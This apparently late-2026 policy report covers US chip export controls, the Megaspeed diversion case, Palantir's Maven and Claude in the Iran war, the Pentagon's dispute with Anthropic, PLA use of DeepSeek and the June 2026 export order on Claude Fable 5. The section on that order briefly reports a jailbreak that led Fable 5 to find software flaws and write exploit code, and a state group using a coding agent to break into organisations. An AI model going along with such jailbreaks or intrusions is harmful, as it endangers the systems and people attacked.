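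Chinese companies have rented access to restricted American chips for several years. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company under American trade restrictions, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies. BIS had made this possible in January 2009, when it issued an opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its rules, a view it confirmed in 2014, as Wiley recounts. A Malaysian data centre could therefore rent a Chinese company chips that nobody could ship to that company without a licence.

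Renting differs from diversion, in which someone orders chips for one country and secretly sends them to another. Diversion to China was already illegal. A company that buys thousands of chips in Southeast Asia could rent them out, divert them, or both, so an inspector needs to know where the chips are and who uses them. A Chinese national now faces charges over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held the usual eight chips, there were more than 7,300 chips in total.

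### Megaspeed

The best-known suspected case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and former Nvidia partner. American authorities allege that it diverted advanced AI chips to China, and Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. No public evidence shows how many did, if any.

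Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls. It has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A complete count could show whether chips are missing, but could not by itself show who used the rest over the internet, and Megaspeed is paying the firm that does the counting.

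Governments have been slow to act on their suspicions. American investigators opened their inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). In June 2025 American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, its former chief executive, whom American officials accuse of having ties to Beijing. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, Evertiq reports. The Commerce Department did not add the company to its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. Megaspeed now needs the department's approval to receive American exports, which it will probably not get, but the listing does not recover the chips it already has.

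Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company spun off from a Chinese gaming firm in 2023, bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's chips. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade American export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November that his government's investigation would continue. He said the authorities had earlier questioned Alice Huang and released her because they had no basis for a prosecution. Reuters could not find her to ask for comment. Singapore is looking for breaches of its own laws, and sending chips abroad in violation of an American licence condition does not necessarily break them, so Singapore could clear Megaspeed even if the United States prosecutes.

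### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 ended the unrestricted use of foreign data centres. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there, so a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba counts as Chinese.

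According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the limit for "significant" is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure that American chip controls use. An operator cannot stay under the limit just by spreading chips over several buildings, because BIS adds together "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources and balance work among themselves as a single system. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

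A data centre that later takes on large Chinese customers needs a licence even if its owner had no part in the original sale of the chips. Foreign manufacturers cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into their own products, although for most other goods, American rules allow foreign products to contain a small share of controlled American parts.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future exports. BIS will decide each application on its merits. It has exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos a user sees, because it considers them less of a security threat. A Chinese online shop can therefore keep renting chips abroad for its recommendations.

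Under a separate part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would divert chips, according to Johnson. Companies with American headquarters, or an American ultimate parent, are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS also says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions or stricter licensing.

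### The threshold in chips

The American control list defines a chip's total processing performance (TPP) as twice its peak number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The definition doubles the figure because manufacturers count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. In practice, TPP is the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits.

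Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Dividing the limit by that figure gives 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3, so a data centre passes the limit with its 759th H100. The same calculation for other Nvidia chips gives these numbers:

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
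| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 and H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 759 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 334 |

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, on the January 2025 rule that BIS never enforced, equates a TPP of 790,000,000 with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. That is about 15,800 per chip, which matches the H100 figure.

DeepSeek said it trained V3, released in late 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100 but slower connections between chips. Their combined TPP is about 32 million, 2.7 times the limit. A Chinese developer would therefore need a licence to rent enough chips abroad for a training run of that size, and frontier developers now use far larger clusters. Without a licence, it could still rent 700 H100s, which is enough to serve a model to many users, or to run smaller experiments and train small distilled models.

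A company could also evade the limit by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. This would work well for answering users' questions, which separate machines can handle independently, but badly for training one large model, because the chips must constantly exchange results over fast connections.

### The Affiliates Rule

BIS takes a subsidiary's parent company into account when the subsidiary rents chips, but in most other cases it does not. Subsidiaries of a company on the Entity List can usually still buy American goods. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025, now suspended, was meant to close this gap by covering firms at least half owned by listed companies.

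The rule would count ownership through other firms and combine the shares of all listed owners. If one listed company held 30 percent of a firm and another held 25 percent, the firm would face the restrictions although neither owner had a majority. An exporter that knew of a listed owner but not the size of its share would have to determine the share or apply for a licence.

When the first year of the suspension ended in November 2026, BIS extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027. BIS did not consider the comments it had received, but is keeping them for later rules. The restrictions will return in January unless BIS acts again. The short extension keeps the rule available as a bargaining tool in trade talks with China, but leaves exporters unsure whether to build the ownership checks the rule would require.

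The Affiliates Rule would not have stopped the Singapore sales of AI models. It applies to subsidiaries of companies on certain Commerce and Treasury lists, which do not include the Pentagon's 1260H list. Even a fully listed subsidiary could argue that using a hosted model is not an export. Washington therefore has a rule in force for Chinese subsidiaries that rent chips, a suspended rule for those that buy goods, and no general rule for those that use models.

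### Can the United States enforce the new rule?

Members of Congress who want tighter controls have welcomed the remote-access rule. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, said that it closed loopholes China had been exploiting for years, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Whether it does so depends largely on whether data-centre operators outside the United States find out who ultimately owns their customers. Company registers in some countries publish little about owners, as researchers found when they tried to trace spyware firms. Even an honest operator may find it hard to recognise a Chinese company that rents through a chain of resellers, and a dishonest operator can claim that it did not know.

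The legal basis is also open to challenge. BIS maintained for years that remote computing was outside its rules, and the November rule narrows that position without withdrawing it. The House of Representatives had tried to settle the matter on 12 January 2026 by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* attributes the bill's passage in the House partly to a perceived gap in BIS's powers. Morrison Foerster calls the November rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable". If the government treats past rentals as violations, operators can point to the government's own opinions of 2009 and 2014.

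The drafting of the rule was also unusual. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, but BIS must now issue licences and investigate violations under it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, as saying "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Operators can ask for changes until 19 January 2027.

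American policy on chip sales also works against the rule. In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider licences for selling some advanced chips directly to China, including Nvidia's H200, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The conditions in the Federal Register cap sales of a chip to China and Macau at half of its American sales and require buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that these sales give Chinese developers more high-end chips than they would otherwise have and make enforcement harder. A Chinese company that needs a licence to rent 759 H200s in Malaysia may be able to get a licence to buy them for use at home. The government would at least know about the purchase, whereas it often did not know about rentals.

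### The cost to other countries

Operators in Southeast Asia bear much of the burden. Wang (2026), in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, warned in August that cloud and data-centre companies there could face heavier compliance duties. After the Megaspeed scandal, analysts told CNA that it could limit Singapore's freedom to act in the chip trade and slow business for its firms. The new licence requirement applies to a Singaporean operator even if all its customers are local. An American cloud company that builds nearby is exempt, so the rule gives it an advantage regardless of how well either company checks its customers.

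American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* says that controls on remote access and on AI systems would probably hinder foreign adversaries, but would probably also limit American innovation. It discusses bills in Congress, not the November rule, which is narrower because it exempts recommender systems and smaller rentals.

The burden could also weaken enforcement. American investigators cannot search a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia on their own authority, and the 2025 inspection of Megaspeed was a joint operation with Singapore. Washington now needs similar help from the five governments whose companies it has made subject to the new licences, and it has threatened to penalise those that do too little.

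## Palantir and other integrators: frontier models in military systems

Chinese companies have reached American models through foreign subsidiaries and, allegedly, false accounts. Armed forces usually get frontier models from a system integrator. The best known is the American company Palantir, whose Maven Smart System helped the United States choose targets in its 2026 war on Iran. NATO and Poland have also bought Maven.

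### What an integrator adds to a model

A language model on its own has no information about current battlefield conditions and cannot act on them. An integrator connects it to current data, to the tools soldiers use, and to computers approved for classified information, and helps the customer's staff learn to use it.

Connecting data sources is a large part of the work. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Before Maven, analysts moved between separate systems for drone video, radar and written intelligence, and sometimes worked from printouts. Maven puts these sources on one map. An officer can pick a target that image-recognition software has marked, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack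 from the same screen.

Palantir links language models to Maven through a software layer called AIP. Staff can use it to ask questions about documents they have uploaded or to build assistants that use military data. The models have to run on classified networks, where few commercial models are available. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that when the department wanted alternatives to its only supplier, he could not "just turn on a few other models that easily".

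Users also need training. In August 2025, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre (2025) in Norway held a course for its staff on the alliance's version of Maven before introducing the software into its exercises.

This division of labour leaves each party with only part of the information. The model's maker knows how it trained and tested the model, but it normally cannot read the questions and answers on a classified network, whereas Anthropic could read those of its Glasswing partners. The integrator knows which data and tools the model is connected to, but the armed forces decide what to ask and what to do with the answer. They know what they attacked and why, but may be unable to tell whether a mistake came from the model, the integrator's software or an outdated database entry. Anyone investigating a mistake would need records from all three.

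### Maven in the war on Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because drones and satellites were collecting far more pictures than analysts could look at. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. The Maven Smart System reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir says that number doubles every six months, which would put it at about 80,000 by May 2026. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget.

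Claude came into Maven through Palantir, which announced with Anthropic in November 2024 that they would bring the model to classified networks. According to CSIS, Claude has powered Maven's language functions since. Maven's computer-vision models find vehicles and buildings in video, while a language model can sort through thousands of those detections for patterns or help an analyst draft a plan. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and language models had made it five times faster again. In military exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Both comparisons concern speed and staffing, not how often the targets were correct.

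The war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites The Guardian and The Washington Post for the claim that Claude was part of the system at the time. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how well Maven had performed. The first day's total is weak evidence of Maven's performance, since planners can prepare a list of fixed targets long before a war starts.

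### What is known about the Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, a strike hit the Shajarah Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. It killed at least 175 people, including scores of young children, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The cause is fairly well documented, though not officially. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that Pentagon investigators had provisionally found the United States responsible. The planners had used Defense Intelligence Agency information that still listed the school building as part of the military base next door. The newspaper's own study of satellite and map data showed that the school was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, so the record was roughly ten years out of date.

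AI's role is much less clear. Early reports suggested that Claude had helped select the school, but according to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, a chatbot apparently had no decisive role. In March, Central Command would not say whether AI was involved. Later press reports, citing American officials, blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had still not released its findings, according to Newsweek. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

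The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike. The statement is self-serving but believable, because a developer can see little of what happens on a classified network. If it is accurate, Anthropic had agreed limits on the military use of its model but had to rely on its customer to report whether it was complying.

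The evidence points more strongly to bad data than to a bad answer from a model. An outdated record could have misled planners even without AI. Maven may still have contributed, because it is designed to bring records together for quick decisions, and a faster process may leave less time for somebody to compare an old record with a recent photograph. The Pentagon has not said whether anyone at Central Command skipped such a check, and this is its most important omission.

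### Sales to NATO and Poland

NATO bought its version of Maven on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which commands the alliance's military operations. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), a statement from the alliance's technology agency, says that the purchase was one of the fastest in NATO's history, taking six months from the first outline of requirements. It lists large language models among the system's functions but does not name their makers. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that NATO did not disclose the price. Janes quoted Vice Admiral Morley as saying that users needed to be careful about how the system was "pouring data in and pulling data out".

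Poland's contract is more recent and its terms are better known. Poland bought Palantir's Maven to support military decisions with AI (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). It signed on 27 November 2026 and is paying about $300 million for five years of access, according to Weeks (2026), in *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software*. The Polish army calls the system Saturn. Faisal (2026), in *Poland Signs $300 Million Palantir Deal*, reports that all data, keys and servers will stay under Polish control.

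That last term would make it harder for Palantir to get the kind of access that Polish experts say NSO Group had to Poland's Pegasus system. Poland would still depend on Palantir for updates and repairs, and on whoever makes the language model. A foreign army that relied on Claude would have been exposed twice in 2026, first to the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic and then to the June export order on Anthropic's newest models.

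These sales of Maven are made openly to American allies and do not go against Washington's wishes, but the United States has less control over the system after delivery. If only Polish staff hold the keys, neither Palantir nor the US government can routinely check which targets the system helps to choose.

Maven also affects how allies share intelligence. Its Machine-Assisted Disclosure function uses a language model to search the rules on what the United States may show foreign partners, then automatically sends releasable material to their networks. Automation should speed up a notoriously slow process, but it also gives a contractor's software a part in deciding which intelligence those partners receive.

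### The American AI Exports Program

The United States has built a formal route for groups of private companies to sell AI abroad with government support. President Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in Executive Order 14320, and the Commerce Department runs it. The rules, published in April (Federal Register, 2026), require each group to offer a "full-stack" package with five layers: hardware and cloud services, data, models, security, and applications. Defence is one of the permitted applications.

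The rules are mainly about ownership. An American company must lead each group. American content should make up at least 51 percent of the value of the hardware. American owners must hold at least 51 percent of any company that owns a model in the package, with some exceptions. No member, subcontractor or local partner may belong to an owner from a "country of concern", a legal category for foreign adversaries.

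The department asks for much less information about who will install and use the system. Applicants mostly do not have to name subcontractors or the local firms that will set up and maintain the package, so the ban on adversary-owned partners is hard to check in advance. They also do not need to know their customers yet. The State Department's licences for military services had a similar gap.

Approval under the programme can bring a faster licence review, help from American diplomats and referrals for federal loans, but it is not an export licence. Any sale still has to comply with the EAR and the ITAR. The government therefore checks a particular buyer later, and only if the goods or services need a licence.

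The first call closed on 30 June 2026 with 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department chose 33 of them. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) reports that 19 companies lead the 33 groups, with several leading more than one. The lead companies include Microsoft, IBM and Palo Alto Networks.

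*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the packages, which combines Salesforce's cloud system, data management and AI agents. The agents run on Salesforce's own models and other companies'. Salesforce already supplies governments in more than 30 countries. American commercial diplomats will present such packages to foreign buyers as a menu.

A second route, which opened to applications on 30 November, lets a group seek support for a single foreign deal and supply only the layers that the deal needs. In June, before either step, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The second route makes that more likely, because its applicants already have a particular deal in mind. It could also give officials better control,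 since they will know the buyer when they decide.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The programme lets the government choose which American systems to promote. The government's dispute with Anthropic was over what a supplier may refuse its own government. In a July 2025 contract, the Pentagon agreed not to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 it asked for new terms permitting "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused.

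On 27 February 2026, the day before the attack on Iran, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave most of them six months to do so. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a "supply chain risk", which required contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. The government had previously reserved this label for firms suspected of ties to foreign adversaries and had never applied it to an American one, according to Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?*, a study for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank.

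Fried makes the government's case. Terms such as "autonomous weapon" are vague, and a democracy leaves their meaning to legislators, courts and commanders. If each supplier wrote its own limits, one operation could comply with one company's terms and break another's. And a company that can withdraw its product during a crisis has a veto over the state. On this view, the Pentagon objected to Anthropic, a private company, having the power to interpret its own limits, and the content of those limits hardly mattered.

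Anthropic argues that a developer remains responsible for what customers do with its system and cannot transfer that responsibility by contract. Its two limits were also narrow, and the Pentagon had worked under them for months. The company argued in court that the designation was unlawful retaliation for its position.

The government's worry about dependence was reasonable, since Claude was the only frontier model in Maven. But the Pentagon has also used a milder remedy than the designation, which forbade other companies to use Claude in their Pentagon work. It has signed agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI and Google to put their models on classified networks. With several suppliers, no single company can stop an operation by refusing, so the Pentagon does not need to punish one that refuses.

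The courts have disagreed, partly because the Pentagon relied on two different laws:

- In March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked enforcement and called the designation "spectacular overreach".
- In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it during the case, giving weight to the military's need for AI in wartime.
- In August a federal court in California found the designation under one of the laws to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.
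- On 25 September an appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That reasoning also applies to other developers, because they all train and update their models, whether or not their contracts limit how the models are used.

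Removing Claude also does not reduce the Pentagon's dependence on Palantir. Palantir says that its software works with different companies' models, so the Pentagon can change the model and keep Maven. Replacing Palantir would mean rebuilding the data connections and interfaces and retraining tens of thousands of users. Palantir has not tried to set limits like Anthropic's, so nobody has tested how much power this dependence gives it.

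### Private integrators in China

DeepSeek, which makes the model that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) prefers, has no similar veto over the PLA's use of it. Its main models are open-weight, so an integrator can adapt one and install it on a military network without asking the company.

*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation study, examined six months of notices on the PLA's procurement website in 2025 and found dozens of requests for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won a majority of the contracts, which Cheung and Lau attribute to speed, since state-owned firms tend to be more cautious. The study does not give the exact share. Reuters reviewed notices and patents itself and confirmed the PLA's interest in Huawei chips, but could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen, according to its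 report in the Taipei Times (2025).

A larger study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found more mixed results. CSET collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and examined the 338 organisations that won at least two. Nearly three-quarters of these reported no state ownership, and together they won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned firms or the research institutes. But 11 of the top 15 winners were state-owned firms or institutes tied to the defence sector, and CSET concludes that these older suppliers still lead.

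Sun (2026), in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push*, cites both studies to argue that private firms deliver most of China's military AI. That fits the DeepSeek contracts better than military AI as a whole. The two studies cover different years and products, so they can both be right. DeepSeek's sudden popularity in 2025 benefited small companies that could install a free model quickly, while established suppliers continued to provide sensors, weapons and large systems. Neither study shows who received most of the money.

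The most prominent private winner is Shanxi 100 Trust, a company with 266 employees in a coal-mining province. It may work on classified projects, and it builds its systems mainly on Huawei's processors. In February 2026 the PLA banned it from all military contracts for a year because it had submitted false documents in a bid. Sun points out that the speed that helps small firms win can also tempt them to exaggerate, so the number of contracts is a poor measure of what the PLA can do.

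Some Chinese military researchers praise DeepSeek because it needs less computing power and runs on Chinese chips. Others found that its largest reasoning model is too big for small drones, and that a more compact one sometimes gave unstable or risky advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. They also complained that tests had used small samples. Police forces are trying the models too, mostly for drafting documents.

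American export controls are hard to apply to suppliers like these. CSET found that the vast majority of the private firms and research institutions in its data were not under American sanctions. Sun adds that the owner of a small company can close it after it is listed and register the same team under a new name, as spyware vendors have done.

Restricting the integrators would also do little to keep the model from the PLA, since any replacement could download the same file. American influence over these systems came earlier, when the models were trained. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that the PLA has requested models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, and that many of these models were trained on chips designed in the United States. If the American accusations of distillation are also correct, some of the systems the PLA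 now buys from small private firms use models trained on answers from American models, whose developers do not sell to the PLA.

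## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Until June 2026, the United States had tried to keep frontier AI from its rivals mainly by restricting chips and the companies that could buy them. That month, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two AI models that Anthropic was already running for customers. Anthropic switched off both models worldwide within hours. The department lifted the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

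### Release, shutdown and return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the restricted programme that began with Mythos Preview. A week before the release, an executive order had set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on releasing frontier models.

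At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, or any company not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore applied to a customer in Paris, a student on a visa in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees in San Francisco.

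Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and kept its older ones running. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that the company was affected immediately because many of its foreign-born staff need the models for their work.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. That model, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, therefore came back first, for American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. This made sense because the government could approve each Mythos customer by name but could not know who was using Fable 5.

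Lutnick confirmed on X that the controls had been relaxed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained available only to a set of American organisations while Anthropic discussed access for its other partners, including foreign ones, with the government.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

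The letter of 12 June did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic later gave an account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner that also sells access to Claude through its cloud, had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

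Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the flaws were minor and already known, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read and fix some code. When the company later ran the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

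Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that if every company had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop, because no company can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak.

The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless makes the case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, writing that if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical questions afterwards. Officials also had a precedent to worry about. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that in September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations.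 The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and the group broke into a small number of its targets.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the Amazon report, but Commerce published no evidence against Anthropic's tests. Those tests show that other models could also find the reported flaws. They don't rule out that someone would have extended the same trick to something worse, though Anthropic says no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. On the public evidence, the report justified a quick repair to the safeguards more than a worldwide shutdown.

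### The terms for lifting the order

Anthropic made that repair by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks incoming requests, to catch the technique in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model. Harmless coding requests are also blocked more often than before.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Commerce dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic lists four:

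- It will give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas important to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will assign staff and computing power to joint research.
- It will help to write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

These are promises and not licence conditions, since Commerce removed the licence requirement altogether. Bove called the result a fragile truce.

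OpenAI accepted similar limits without an order. The government asked it to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models, and it released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. If so, an informal request may now have much the same effect as the June letter, with no licence for anyone to challenge.

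The episode also alarmed allies, who had lost access without notice. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

### Is answering a prompt from abroad an export?

Commerce cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR, that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is an EAR rule on military intelligence, under which BIS may tell a company that it needs a licence because a foreign intelligence service might obtain the item. That rule applies to particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Commerce used it to require a licence for foreign persons of every nationality. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities provided a factual basis for the concern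 about foreign intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for such a broad requirement.

Both grounds also require an export. When an engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check some code, the prompt travels to a server, the model runs there, and a text answer goes back. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the order, points out that the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

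The government first has to show that the model is an item export law covers. Model weights probably qualify, since anyone who has them has the working model. But Commerce named the models themselves, which would be a first, and did not say what made them controlled technology. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Commerce identified no such item in its letter.

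The EAR also exempts software that its owner has published widely, which the essay considers a plausible defence for Anthropic. If using Fable 5 over the internet counts as receiving it, then Anthropic had offered it to the whole public, which looks like publication. If using it does not count as receiving it, the engineer in Toronto received no export. Commerce could reply that customers accept terms restricting how they use the model, so it was never freely available.

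The next step is to show that access counts as sending or releasing the model. For foreigners inside the United States, the deemed export rule requires a release of technology or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does not release it, because access alone does not reveal how the technology works. For users abroad, BIS has long held that remote use is not an export, based on three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. All three were still on its website when Commerce sent the letter.

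Distillation gives the government its best reply, since Anthropic itself complains that rivals copy its models' abilities by collecting their answers.

The essay responds by comparing a model's answers to compiled software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that people can hardly read. The deemed export rule leaves out object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from it with much work. The essay argues that a model's answer likewise should not count as a release just because it could be used for distillation.

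The analogy is good but incomplete. The exemption covers only releases inside the United States, and sending controlled object code to Toronto is still an export. The analogy therefore helps Anthropic's foreign employees and the student in Boston more than the engineer in Canada, whose case depends on the cloud opinions. Distillation also takes a great many answers, so the distillation argument might support a limit on mass querying but does little to justify a ban on a single question.

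Another theory avoids the problem of release. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual answer might be controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled item. An answer containing the design of a missile part, for example, would plainly leave the country when a foreign user received it. This theory seems sounder, but it would justify controls only on particular answers, not on a whole model, and Commerce did not rely on it.

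Under the existing rules, an ordinary answer to a prompt from abroad is probably not an export. BIS's later conduct supports this reading. When it wanted to limit rented computing in November 2026, it applied the licence requirement to the chips rather than to customers' remote use of them.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer based in the United States with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion said that Fable 5 was integral to its platform, that it had a contractual right to use the model, and that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026).

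Legion dropped the case once access returned. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the case had been about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning". That question remains open, and no judgment prevents Commerce from sending a similar letter to another developer. A short-lived order is hard to challenge because the harm may end before a judge decides.

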